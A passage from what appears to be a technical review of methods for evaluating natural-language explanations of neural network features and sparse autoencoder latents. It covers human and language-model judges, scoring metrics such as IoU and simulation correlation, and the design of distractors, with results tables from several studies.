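A simple rating is usually cheap because the researcher doesn't have to choose or check any distractors. Hoyle and colleagues paid $2.50 for a rating survey and $3 for an intrusion survey, which at their rate of $15 an hour is ten and twelve minutes of work. Using a language model as the judge costs far less. Rahimi and colleagues spent less than a dollar in total on all their ChatGPT ratings and a second, intrusion-like task. But most of the saving is lost when a rubric requires the judge to form an interpretation and check it against several kinds of evidence, as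 Bricken and colleagues found.

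## Matching written explanations to features

A written explanation gives two judges the same description to assess, even if one would have interpreted the same sentences as being about "citrus" and the other as being about "food". The score then also depends on the writer of that description, usually a language model.

### Grading, choosing and marking

Researchers use three tasks to have human judges evaluate explanations of features. In grading, the judge sees one explanation next to the feature's strongest exemplars and says how well it fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) calls this perhaps the most common way to evaluate explanations of neurons. In choosing, the judge sees several explanations of the same feature and picks the best. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) describes a crowd study of this kind, in which the judges looked at images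 that activated the feature strongly and images that activated it weakly. In marking, the judge says whether each input in a set contains the described concept. The researcher then compares the marks with the feature's activations, so the judge needs to know nothing about the feature.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of automatic explanations that used both grading and choosing. It tested how best to present a neuron's activations to the language model that writes the explanation. GPT-3.5, and later GPT-4, explained neurons in GPT-2 XL from five prompts. The original prompt listed every token with its activation. The "Summary" prompt gave the plain text followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens.

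Five of the researchers acted as judges because they thought the task was too complex for crowd workers. Each judged one neuron from each of the model's 48 layers, for a total of 240 evaluations per explaining model. They graded all five explanations from 1 to 5 and picked the best, without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5: mean grade | GPT-3.5: chosen as best | GPT-4: mean grade | GPT-4: chosen as best |
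|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.49 | 14% | 4.37 | 20% |
| Summary | 4.31 | 33% | 4.40 | 20% |
| Highlighted tokens | 4.05 | 18% | 4.27 | 18% |
| Highlights and summary | 4.20 | 20% | 4.35 | 22% |
| Highlights, summary and activation values | 3.84 | 15% | 4.31 | 20% |

For GPT-4, judges chose each prompt's explanation very close to 20% of the time, the rate expected if they had picked at random among the five. For GPT-3.5, grades and choices differed somewhat. The Summary prompt scored only a tenth of a point better than the next-best prompt, yet judges chose it far more often. The original prompt scored a third of a point worse than the next-worst prompt, yet judges chose the two about equally often. A choice records only which explanation the judge liked best, so choices can exaggerate small differences among the best prompts and hide larger ones among the worst.

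The high grades can't be generalized to ordinary neurons, because Lee and colleagues drew their sample from neurons that an automatic test had already scored as fairly well explained.

### Why the strongest exemplars can't expose a broad explanation

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng use images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo to illustrate the main weakness of grading. An imaginary neuron activates only on the dogs and the cat, so the right explanation is "pet". A judge who sees only those three images would find "animal" just as good, since it also fits all three. Seeing that the neuron doesn't activate on the bear would reveal the mistake.

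The judge has measured recall, the fraction of activating inputs that contain the concept, but not precision, the fraction of inputs containing the concept that activate the feature. "Animal" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. Precision alone has the opposite problem, since "dog" and "cat" both reach 1 although each misses part of what the neuron responds to. Intersection over union accounts for both errors. It divides the number of inputs that activate the feature and contain the concept by the number that do at least one of the two. "Pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33.

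Kopf and colleagues add that the images that activate a neuron most strongly may not represent its ordinary behaviour. An explanation can therefore fit every image the judge sees and still be wrong about most of the inputs that activate the neuron. Researchers keep using the method partly because it takes little work, since they can measure recall without looking at any other inputs.

### The missing-labels and extra-labels checks

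Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turned the pet example into a general test of scoring metrics. They started with a correct explanation and labels marking which inputs contained the concept, then altered the labels in two ways. In the missing-labels check, they removed half of the positive labels at random, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. In the extra-labels check, they added positive labels to random inputs until the number of positive labels doubled, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases.

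They ran the checks on real neurons and other units in eight settings, covering image and language models, and on idealised neurons that matched a concept perfectly. They recorded how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passed if this happened for more than 90% of neurons in every check. The labels came from datasets, and no human judges took part. Here are the rates for the real units:

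| Metric | Score fell after removing labels | Score fell after adding labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
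| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |

Of 18 metrics, only the last five passed. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and AUPRC summarises the trade-off between them.

Recall can't fall when somebody adds labels, because every activating input still has its label. The failure of balanced accuracy is less obvious and matters more in practice. It averages the judge's accuracy on activating inputs and on non-activating ones, so it is what a researcher measures by testing an explanation on equal numbers of both, as Paulo and colleagues do with 100 texts of each kind. If a feature activates on a fraction $\gamma$ of all inputs and the explanation covers twice as many, the extra inputs make up $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the non-activating ones. Balanced accuracy therefore changes by

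$$\Delta = -\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

For a citrus latent that activates on one sentence in a thousand, this is a drop from 100% to 99.95%, although half of the sentences that the explanation covers don't activate the latent. If the 100 non-activating texts are drawn at random, about nine tests in ten will contain none of the sentences that the explanation wrongly covers. IoU and precision fall from 1 to 0.5 in the same situation, however rare the feature is. Near distractors also expose an overly broad explanation, because they deliberately include sentences that it wrongly covers.

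AUC has the same weakness. It equals the accuracy of a judge who uses the explanation to tell a random activating input from a random non-activating one, so forced-choice tests with random distractors have it too. Correlation fails when researchers compute it on a sample that is half strongest activations and half random inputs, because it then comes close to measuring recall.

Because real explanations are not random sets of labels, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng repeated the extra-labels check on 1,000 neurons of one image classifier, replacing each concept with the smallest broader category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. They call the results essentially identical. The same metrics passed, but some of the rates changed a lot. The rate for balanced accuracy rose from 0% to 65%, probably because a real category is often more than twice as large as the concept inside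 it, while the rate for recall stayed at 0%.

A separate test supports the same conclusion. It used units whose correct explanation is known, such as the output neurons of a classifier, and measured how well each metric ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores near 0. Correlation on all inputs scored 0.88, recall 0.67, and correlation on the top-and-random sample 0.66. Neurons inside a network may behave differently from these units.

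### A crowd study that goes beyond the top images

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng knew of no human study that had used a metric that passes both checks. The $720 crowd study by Oikarinen and colleagues used such a metric. People marked images, and the researchers computed the correlation between the marks and neuron activations. The study covered 100 random neurons from a late layer of each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Five methods each supplied one explanation per neuron, for a total of 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs.

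Workers on Mechanical Turk saw 15 images at a time and were asked, for example, to select all the images that contain a ground beetle. The instructions told them to look up the term if they didn't know it. Each task paid five cents and took about 15 seconds. The workers' question was much simpler than the one Lee and colleagues had reserved for themselves, so it doesn't require judges who understand neurons.

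The difficulty is choosing the images. Written for $N$ images, the correlation is an average with one term per image:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i, \qquad z_i = \frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$, $c_i$ is the estimated probability that the image contains the concept, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each. If 50 of the 50,000 test images contain ground beetles, a random sample of 90 will miss all 50 more than nine times in ten, and the answers will be almost useless for judging the explanation.

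Importance sampling draws the informative images more often and corrects for it afterwards. If image $j$ has probability $q_j$ of being the next one drawn, the estimate from $n$ draws is

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{z_j}{N q_j}$$

An image that is 100 times more likely to be drawn than under random sampling gets a hundredth of the weight, so the estimate is not biased towards recall as it is with the uncorrected top-and-random sample. The estimate varies least when $q_j$ is proportional to the size of $z_j$. Because $z_j$ is unknown until people have marked the image, the researchers used SigLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, to guide the choice of $q_j$.

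People also make mistakes, and when a concept is rare, a few wrong answers can badly distort the results. The researchers therefore started with a probability that the concept was present and updated it with each answer. If that probability is 5% and workers are right 85% of the time, one "yes" raises it to 23% and a second raises it to 63%. A vote would simply count the concept as present after two "yes" answers. They either took the starting probability from SigLIP or used one fixed value for all images.

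With the fixed value, the updating did barely better than a majority vote. With SigLIP's guesses, it reached a similar error at about a fifth of the cost. Most of that saving therefore comes from SigLIP's guesses about the images, not from a better way of combining human answers. The final design used 90 images per pair and two raters per image, which cost 72 cents a pair. Its expected error in the correlation was about 16% with the fixed value and 12% with SigLIP's guesses.

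Oikarinen and colleagues report that image selection cuts the cost about 30-fold and that combining answers cuts it about another 5-fold, which together account for the fall from $108,000 to $720. The abstract of the revised paper, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., CVPR 2026), gives lower figures of about 13-fold and 3-fold, or 40-fold together, but its conclusion keeps the larger ones.

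The mean correlations were as follows, with standard errors between 0.006 and 0.022:

| Explanation method | ResNet-50, fixed start | ResNet-50, SigLIP start | ViT-B-16, fixed start | ViT-B-16, SigLIP start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| DnD | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
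| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, even though it had to pick a single concept from a fixed list. DnD and MAIA use language models and can write any explanation. The researchers think Linear Explanations won because it is the only method that fits the entire range of activations, while the language-model methods concentrate on the strongest ones and produce explanations that are too specific. Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to find its concepts, which could have given it an advantage in the columns where SigLIP supplies the starting probability, but it leads in the other two columns as well.

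Oikarinen and colleagues had chosen the five methods using a cheaper automatic test, with SigLIP instead of people, and they report that the order of the methods remained stable in the human test. For ViT-B-16 it was exactly the same. For ResNet-50, DnD rose from fourth in the automatic test to second with the fixed start, although its lead over CLIP-Dissect was smaller than the standard error. The winner was the same in both tests, but the automatic test is less reliable for ranking the rest. The researchers also warn that crowd workers without domain knowledge may favour simple descriptions over accurate ones that require expertise.

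### A poor explanation or an incoherent feature

The best method averaged a correlation of only about 0.2. A low score alone doesn't show whether the explanation is poor or the neuron responds to such a mixture of things that no short explanation could describe it.

One way to test whether an explanation is at fault is to keep the feature and change the explanation. In an example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), a public database described a latent as concerning web development instructions. Texts that a model generated from that description did not activate the latent, but texts generated from a narrower description, which named the Dart programming language and some of its components, activated it strongly. No people judged these texts, but the comparison shows that the first description was at fault. The database described another latent as "third-person singular verbs", but its actual trigger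 was the word "Hates" in film titles.

Descriptions that are too broad seem to be common. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a latent that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears elsewhere in the texts, the model that writes the description has no evidence that "Hello" matters. In an informal check, again without human judges, the researchers turned descriptions into automatic search patterns and compared the matches with the activations. About half of the latents had nearly perfect descriptions, and the rest had descriptions that were too broad to varying degrees.

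Longer explanations also help show why a score is low. In the automatic test with SigLIP, a version of Linear Explanations that took its concepts from labelled data scored 0.18 on ResNet-50 with one concept per neuron and 0.29 with an average of 4.4, so the limit of one concept accounted for part of the low score. But a neuron that needs four concepts may well be polysemantic. An explanation score measures how well words can predict a feature's activations, so a higher score doesn't mean the neuron is more coherent. For example, "dogs or cars" could perfectly explain a neuron that activates on exactly those two things, although a judge asked to rate its exemplars would find no single property they share.

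*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for sorting these cases by hand. Three language models explain each latent, and three metrics score the explanations. A researcher then compares the explanations with the activating texts and assigns a category. In two categories, the explanation is at fault because it missed either a surface pattern the texts share, such as a word ending, or a shared context, such as a topic or tone. Another category, "noisy activation", is for latents whose activating texts have no coherent pattern.

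The tool also has a category for pairs of latents that split one concept arbitrarily, for instance when each activates on different mathematical terms. Each latent looks coherent by itself, and the explanation "mathematical terms" gets full marks because it fits every exemplar. But its precision is low, since half of the terms activate the other latent. Rewriting the explanation can't fix this if nothing distinguishes the two halves.

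Kim and colleagues treat agreement between the three explaining models as a sign of reliability. They acknowledge that the models may share biases, so they add the scores and human inspection. The researcher inspects only a small part of the 16,384 latents in their case study, and a classifier trained on the researcher's decisions labels most of the others.

An intrusion trial can give a quicker first indication because it needs no written explanation. If judges reliably find the intruder but the explanation scores badly, the exemplars share a pattern that the explanation doesn't capture. If judges do badly on both tasks, the problem is probably the feature itself, unless the judges lacked the background knowledge to recognise the pattern.

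## Predicting activations on new inputs

Someone who knows what activates a feature should be able to predict how it will respond to an input they have never seen. To test this, a researcher records the feature's activation on such an input and asks a judge to predict it without seeing the recorded value. The judge may have to say which of two inputs activates the feature, whether a single text activates it, or how strongly each word activates it.

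The judge can either find the feature's pattern from exemplars or read an explanation by someone who has already tried to find it. The clearest human results come from studies that use exemplars, while researchers who score latents mostly give explanations to language model judges.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues ran the exemplar version in 2020 on channels of Inception V1, a network that classifies photographs. Each participant saw two new photographs in the middle of the screen, only one of which activated the channel strongly. Nine images that activated it strongly appeared on one side, and nine that activated it weakly appeared on the other. With no time limit, the participant clicked on the photograph they expected to activate the channel strongly, chose one of three confidence levels, and then saw the right answer.

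To find the photographs, the researchers averaged each channel's activation over all image positions and ranked 50,000 photographs by the result. The weak photograph in the middle came from the bottom 20, and the strong one came from those ranked 91st to 110th. Different participants saw different selections, so the results don't depend on a few pictures that happened to favor them.

Experiment I compared trials with photographs as exemplars, trials with synthetic images, and trials with no exemplars. A computer makes a synthetic image by adjusting it until the channel responds as strongly as possible. Many researchers treated such images as showing what a channel detects, and Borowski and colleagues included the photographs only as a baseline. Ten people who knew this kind of network each did 45 main trials of each type, one for each of 45 channels. The researchers had picked 36 of the channels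 at random and the other nine because they looked easy to interpret.

Participants chose correctly in 92% (± 2 points) of trials with photographs and 82% (± 4 points) of trials with synthetic images, where guessing gives 50% and the margins are two standard errors. Without exemplars, people were close to chance. This suggests that participants weren't choosing strongly activating photographs just because they looked more striking, which would have required no knowledge of the channel.

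Guessing hides part of the gap between the two kinds of exemplar. If a person knows the answer in a fraction $k$ of the trials and guesses in the rest, their accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

Under this simple model, participants knew the answer in 84% of trials with photographs and 64% of trials with synthetic images. They were also more often very confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

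People predicted better than their own impressions suggested. Before the main trials, they rated how intuitively the synthetic images explained a channel's strongest photographs, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating was roughly neutral, although the three channels in this task came from a collection chosen for being interpretable. Borowski and colleagues report that they were often surprised when participants picked the right photograph, and that they don't know how participants did it. A judge can therefore predict correctly without being able to name the property.

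The researchers also made the task about as easy as possible because they wanted an upper limit on how much the images help. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the ranking, and harder pairs might give much lower scores. The weak exemplars helped too. The researchers measured channels before the ReLU step, so activations could fall far below zero, and the photographs at the bottom of the ranking can look distinctive. A person can then answer correctly by recognising the weak photograph, and three participants said the weak exemplars had played an important part in their decisions. A latent is exactly zero on nearly every input, so the same design would not provide this second clue for latents.

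A second experiment, with 13 lay people and 10 experts, also compared one exemplar with nine. Lay people did about as well as experts. With nine strong and nine weak exemplars, accuracy was 91% for photographs, about the same as in the first experiment, and 72% for synthetic images, ten points lower than before. These early results come from one image network, and the researchers believed they were the first on how well people predict activations inside a network. They support using real inputs as exemplars, but give little idea of how well people would predict latent activations in a language model.

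### Simulation

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain neurons in the older model GPT-2 and scored the explanations with a method called simulation. Simulation gives a language model an explanation and a text and asks it to predict the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded activations. The crowd study of image explanations used the same statistic, but calculated it over images instead of tokens. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated.

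Suppose that in a text of 20 tokens, the citrus latent has an activation of 8 on "lemon", 2 on "marmalade" and 0 on the other 18. The table shows how five predictions would score. All five are correctly zero on those 18 tokens.

| Predicted for "lemon" | Predicted for "marmalade" | Correlation | Tokens correctly called active or inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.00 | 20 of 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.85 | 20 of 20 |
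| 2 | 8 | 0.43 | 20 of 20 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.97 | 19 of 20 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.19 | 19 of 20 |

The strongest activations largely determine the correlation, so missing "lemon" removes most of the score, while missing "marmalade" barely lowers it. Counting yes-or-no answers gives the two misses equal weight and can't distinguish the first three rows.

Simulation is also expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents on 100 texts each would cost about $18,700 with the open model Llama 70B as a judge that predicts one token at a time. A faster version that makes all the predictions at once would cost $3,600, but it needs probabilities that the providers of the best closed models don't release. To save money, researchers usually score each explanation on a few texts, some with the highest activations and some drawn at random. A correlation computed on such a sample comes close to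 measuring recall.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues asked for yes-or-no answers instead of numbers. In detection, the judge reads an explanation and five texts and says which texts activate the latent. In fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked, and the judge says whether the marks are in the right places. Both scores are the fraction of correct answers. The activating texts are drawn equally from every activation decile. Each test costs less than a fifth as much as the faster version of simulation.

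Detection differs little from explanation matching. The detection prompt asks which texts "possess" the described feature, much as the crowd workers in the previous section had to say which images contained a ground beetle. The judge has to decide how literally to take the description, and the worked example in the prompt offers little help. Its explanation is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", and its sample answer marks a text about a tackle and a guard as a match but not one about a defensive end, although neither text mentions a tight end.

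Fuzzing is closer to simulation, because both depend on which tokens are active. Across 800 explanations, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.75. But checking marked tokens is easier than predicting which tokens are active. One latent, described as responding to web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge only had to recognise a marked web address in fuzzing, but in simulation it had to work out which parts of the address activated the latent, which the explanation didn't specify. Detection and fuzzing can also disagree, for example when an explanation names the right words but not the contexts in which they activate the latent.

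Guessing would score 50%, and Paulo and colleagues also measured how useless explanations score. Random explanations had a median of 0.51 on both tests. Explanations for an autoencoder with random, untrained weights scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. For a trained autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B, the medians were 0.76 and 0.74. So a typical explanation, written and judged by Llama 3.1 70B, scores about halfway between useless and perfect. The measured baseline is more helpful than the 50% expected from guessing, because an untrained autoencoder could have had latents that were easy to describe.

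The choice of judge affects simulation scores more than detection or fuzzing scores. Llama 70B and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced similar distributions of detection and fuzzing scores, but Claude's simulation scores were higher on average. Simulation scores therefore partly reflect the judge's skill at predicting activation values.

### What people said about the same explanations

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to grade explanations. The graders saw an explanation and a text and chose one of four grades, from "not related to the text" to "describes the activation of the tokens". The study used 81 explanations and 700 texts, and averaged each explanation's grade over at least five texts. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human grades, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

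These people did the grading task from the previous section, and only the language model made predictions. The correlations show that explanations people rated highly tended to let a model predict well, but not that people would have made the same predictions. With only 81 explanations, a difference of 0.1 between correlations is also too small to establish that fuzzing agrees best with human ratings.

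In the *C2R* study of June 2026, three annotators recruited at a university predicted activations for 30 latents. For each one, they read 15 texts that activated the latent, with the active tokens highlighted, and each wrote a sentence of at most 30 words to explain the pattern. They then picked out which of 15 new texts they thought would activate the latent, making 450 predictions each. A language model also wrote explanations from the same exemplars, and GPT-5-mini made predictions from those.

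| Compared with GPT-5-mini | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that matched | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.6% |
| Correlation of latent scores | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Each annotator disagreed with the model on only 10 to 15 of the 450 predictions, yet the correlations are modest. One reason is that each latent's score is based on 15 answers, so a single changed answer moves it by nearly 7 percentage points. Most latents also score high, with GPT-5-mini averaging about 92% correct on the two types of autoencoder that supplied the 30 latents. When many latents' scores differ by only one or two answers, a dozen changed answers can reorder them. The correlation also depends on which latents the changed answers affect. Annotator 3 matched the model slightly less often than annotator 1 did, but had a much higher correlation.

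Agreement between people and GPT-5-mini is weak evidence that either is right. If GPT-5-mini was wrong on about 8% of these predictions, as it was on average, and people differed from it on less than 3%, then people must have made most of the same mistakes. Some texts apparently misled both, which suggests that the problem lies in the latents or the exemplars rather than in a quirk of the model.

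The published example of the task shows how this could happen. The explanation describes words for round or circular shapes, and the new texts include "The eleventh round of 2020 Monster Energy Super", where "round" means a stage of a competition. A person and a model would probably both predict that the latent doesn't activate on this text, and both would be wrong if the latent responds to the word "round" regardless of its meaning.

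The annotators also had more information than GPT-5-mini, which received only an explanation. They had read the exemplars and could compare a new text with what they remembered. Because they wrote their own explanations, the study repeats both explaining and predicting, so a disagreement can't be traced to either step. Giving people the same explanations that GPT-5-mini received would be a cleaner test of the model as a judge.

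### Yes-or-no and graded prediction

Paulo and colleagues defend yes-or-no scoring by appealing to sparsity. A latent is zero on almost every token, so a judge who knows when it is active, and always guesses its average strength, would account for most of the variation in its activations. In the second row of the citrus table, for example, predicting 5 for both words gives a correlation of 0.85, which corresponds to 71% of the variance. On this view, the main difficulty is predicting when a latent is active, and how strongly it activates is a detail.

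Activation strength can carry meaning, though. For the Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied, nearly all the strong activations were on Arabic text, but most of the weakest were not. A yes-or-no test that draws equally from all deciles penalises the explanation "Arabic script" for every weak activation it fails to predict. A test of relative strength would credit it for predicting that Arabic text activates the latent most.

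Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, compared the two kinds of scoring on 80 artificial features whose rules they had written. Each feature responded strongly to one kind of input, weakly to a second and not at all to a third. A citrus feature, for example, might respond strongly to lemons, weakly to oranges and not at all to taxes. For each feature, they wrote a correct explanation and a false one that swapped the strong and weak inputs. They then used 18 held-out sets of three inputs to check whether each method scored the correct explanation higher. The scoring was automatic, and no people took part.

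| What the scoring method asks for | Features where the correct explanation won | Share won, counting ties as half |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking of three inputs by strength | 80 of 80 | 100% |
| The strength, on a scale of equal intervals | 67 of 80 | 88% |
| Yes or no (detection) | 22 at most | 58% |
| Yes or no (AutoInterp style) | 22 at most | 31% |
| Yes or no on marked text (adapted from fuzzing) | 22 at most | 24% |

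The weak results for yes-or-no scoring come from the test's design. Both explanations name the same active inputs, so a judge who followed them perfectly would give the same answers for both, producing a tie. The last two figures are more surprising because they are well below the 50% that constant ties would give. Those methods scored the false explanation higher more often than the correct one. Perhaps the judge answered "no" for inputs that the correct explanation called weak, but "yes" for the same inputs when given the false explanation. If so, yes-or-no answers also depend on how much activation the judge thinks is enough for a "yes", while a ranking doesn't require that decision.

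Equal intervals have a different weakness, because they run from zero to the feature's highest activation and one extreme value can crowd the rest into a few intervals. If a feature reaches 100 once but otherwise stays between 2 and 9, a scale of ten intervals puts every other activation in the lowest one. Simulation has the same problem when researchers use equal intervals for the activations. Zhang and Wang's ranking method avoids it by sorting a feature's inputs into low, medium and high groups by how strongly they activate it. Each question shows one input from each group, and the judge has to put all three in the right order. A judge who guesses will be right one time in six on average.

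They also applied the ranking method to the latents of real autoencoders, again with language models as judges, and compared the latents that account for most of the activation with the rest. Averaged over all the autoencoders, the dominant latents scored 61.8% and the others 64.1%. In two autoencoders the gap was much larger, at 11.8 and 9.5 points, but a yes-or-no test on the same latents found practically no gap. This comparison favours the ranking method, since they picked these two autoencoders because the ranking had shown a gap there. In six autoencoders, the gap ranged from 3 to 19 points depending on the combination of explaining and judging models.

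People could also make graded predictions without producing numbers. Choosing between two photographs already ranks two inputs, although the activations in Experiment I were so far apart that the task was nearly a question of whether the feature was on or off. Borowski and colleagues proposed a finer-grained version, with photographs that produce more similar activations.

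## Random, near and faulty distractors

In every format except the plain rating, a judge's score depends on which wrong answer the researcher offers, even if the feature and its exemplars stay the same.

### Five ways to draw a distractor

The table shows the main kinds of distractor for the citrus feature, with an activation of 8 on "lemon" and 2 on "marmalade".

| How the researcher draws the distractor | Example | What the judge must notice |
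|---|---|---|
| At random | "The company may deduct the loss from its taxable income" | The exemplars mention food |
| From inputs that activate another feature | "The court dismissed the appeal on Friday" | The exemplars mention food |
| By similarity to the exemplars | "The apples from the lower field went to the cider press" | The fruit is always citrus |
| From a weaker part of the feature's own range | "He spread marmalade on his toast" | Strong and weak inputs differ |
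| As an altered copy of an exemplar | "She squeezed a tomato over the fish" | The lemon matters, and the fish does not |

The marmalade sentence activates the feature, so a judge who says it is about citrus is right. The judge still has to say that it activates the feature less than the other sentences do.

Random distractors remain common. In *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a language model read an explanation of a latent and had to pick out the texts that activate it from a set that included random non-activating texts. The procedure comes from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. The study compared latents that drop out when a concept becomes more specific with latents that stay active, and the groups' average scores were often within each other's error bars. The groups may be equally easy to explain, or random distractors may be too easy to tell apart from activating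 texts to reveal a difference.

Chang and colleagues require an intruder to be probable in some other topic, which keeps out words that would look odd anywhere. Paulo and Belrose use a similar rule for sentences, but it excludes much less. In their autoencoders 32 latents are active on each token, so practically every text activates some other latent. The rule can still make rare subjects come up more often if the researcher first picks another latent and then one of its texts, but it doesn't make the distractor resemble the exemplars.

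### What a broad explanation scores

Suppose a language model explains the citrus latent as "sentences about fruit". A judge applies the explanation literally to 10 exemplars and 10 distractors and answers "yes" or "no" for each.

| Distractors | Right answers with "fruit" | Score of "fruit" | Score of "citrus fruit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random | 10 + 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 random, 5 about other fruit | 10 + 5 | 75% | 100% |
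| 10 about other fruit | 10 + 0 | 50% | 100% |

If a share $h$ of the distractors fits the broad explanation, the explanation scores $1-h/2$. The researcher sets $h$, so the 75% in the middle row depends as much on the test as on the explanation. If the researcher leaves $h$ to chance, it will be tiny.

In an intrusion trial with five items, a judge who has understood only "fruit" always finds a random intruder but has to guess when the intruder is another fruit. The judge scores 100% when every intruder is random, 60% when half are other fruits, and 20% when all are. Near distractors lower an intrusion score more than a yes-or-no score because a guess among five items is right less often than a guess between two.

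Distractors reveal only explanations that are too broad. If five of the ten exemplars mention lemons, the explanation "lemons" is too narrow, but it scores 75% in every row because the judge wrongly rejects the other five exemplars and correctly rejects every distractor.

### Looking for the inputs that a broad explanation gets wrong

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, applied similar reasoning to the simulation scores that Bills and colleagues had published for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" and an explanation that says "2000 and 2001". The scoring set has five texts with the highest activations and five random ones. The explanation is wrong about half of what it covers, but the mistake can only show if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If $n$ per cent of texts do,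 the chance is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{n}{100}\right)^5 \approx \tfrac{5n}{100}$$

With one such text in a thousand, about one test in 200 would have any opportunity to catch the error.

They then looked for errors of this kind in a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and wrote a sentence around each one, and the researchers recorded whether the neuron activated. They checked the sentences by hand and removed the invalid ones, which made up fewer than 5%. Only 64% of the words that fit an explanation activated the neuron, and the explanations covered only half of the strings that did activate it. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

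These error rates had almost no correlation with the published scores (−0.1), but the scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow would weaken any correlation. The researchers compared explanations with activations directly, without judges. In a test with judges, though, the Thursday sentence would make a good near distractor for people who think the neuron responds to days of the week. Because the method starts from the explanation, it finds the inputs on which that explanation is most likely to fail.

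*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws near distractors from the autoencoder instead. The study tests each explanation on up to 50 texts that activate the latent, once alongside 50 random texts that don't and once alongside up to 50 texts that don't but do activate a latent with a similar direction. Latents with similar directions often have related meanings, so the nearest neighbour of a citrus latent might respond to apples. Two language models write explanations and judge each other's, and no people take part. The study reports the two scores separately, which is more useful than combining them, because a combined score of 75% could come from an explanation that is right about random texts and wrong about all near ones, or from one that is moderately unreliable on both.

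Latents with similar directions don't always differ in a way a reader could see. When two latents split one concept arbitrarily, like the pairs Kim and colleagues describe, the texts that activate one are the near distractors for the other. A low score against near distractors can therefore result from the arbitrary boundary the autoencoder learned, even when all the exemplars clearly share a property.

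### A shortcut in a protein model

Matched distractors exposed a shortcut in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, an August 2026 study of a network that predicts protein structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 common kinds, and biologists call each position a residue. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw five stretches of protein with some residues marked and had to find the one that did not belong to the latent.

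The language model was right in 34.3% of 5,640 trials, against 20% for guessing. A rule based only on which amino acids were marked was right in 36.3%. Of the 17 latents that passed the study's 50% threshold with the language model as judge, 16 also passed with that rule. The model could therefore have reached its score without using the surrounding protein.

In 150 trials, the most common marked amino acid in the intruder happened to be the same as in the exemplars. The judge found the intruder in 15.3% of these trials, which is not statistically different from guessing, compared with 34.6% of the other trials for the same 93 latents.

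One latent that passed the test activates on the amino acid histidine in the three-residue motif histidine–arginine–aspartate, and on no other residue in proteins that contain the motif. A judge could spot the intruder without recognising the motif, by noticing that four stretches have a marked histidine and the fifth has something else. Testing whether the judge recognises the motif would require an intruder with a marked histidine outside it. The study recommends intruders matched like this whenever the question is about biological context. However, its prompt told the judge to start from the identity of the marked residues, so the instructions may explain part of the weakness.

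### Random networks and easy tests

If a test is too easy, latents from a network or autoencoder that has learned little should also pass it. Several researchers have checked whether they do, always using language models as judges.

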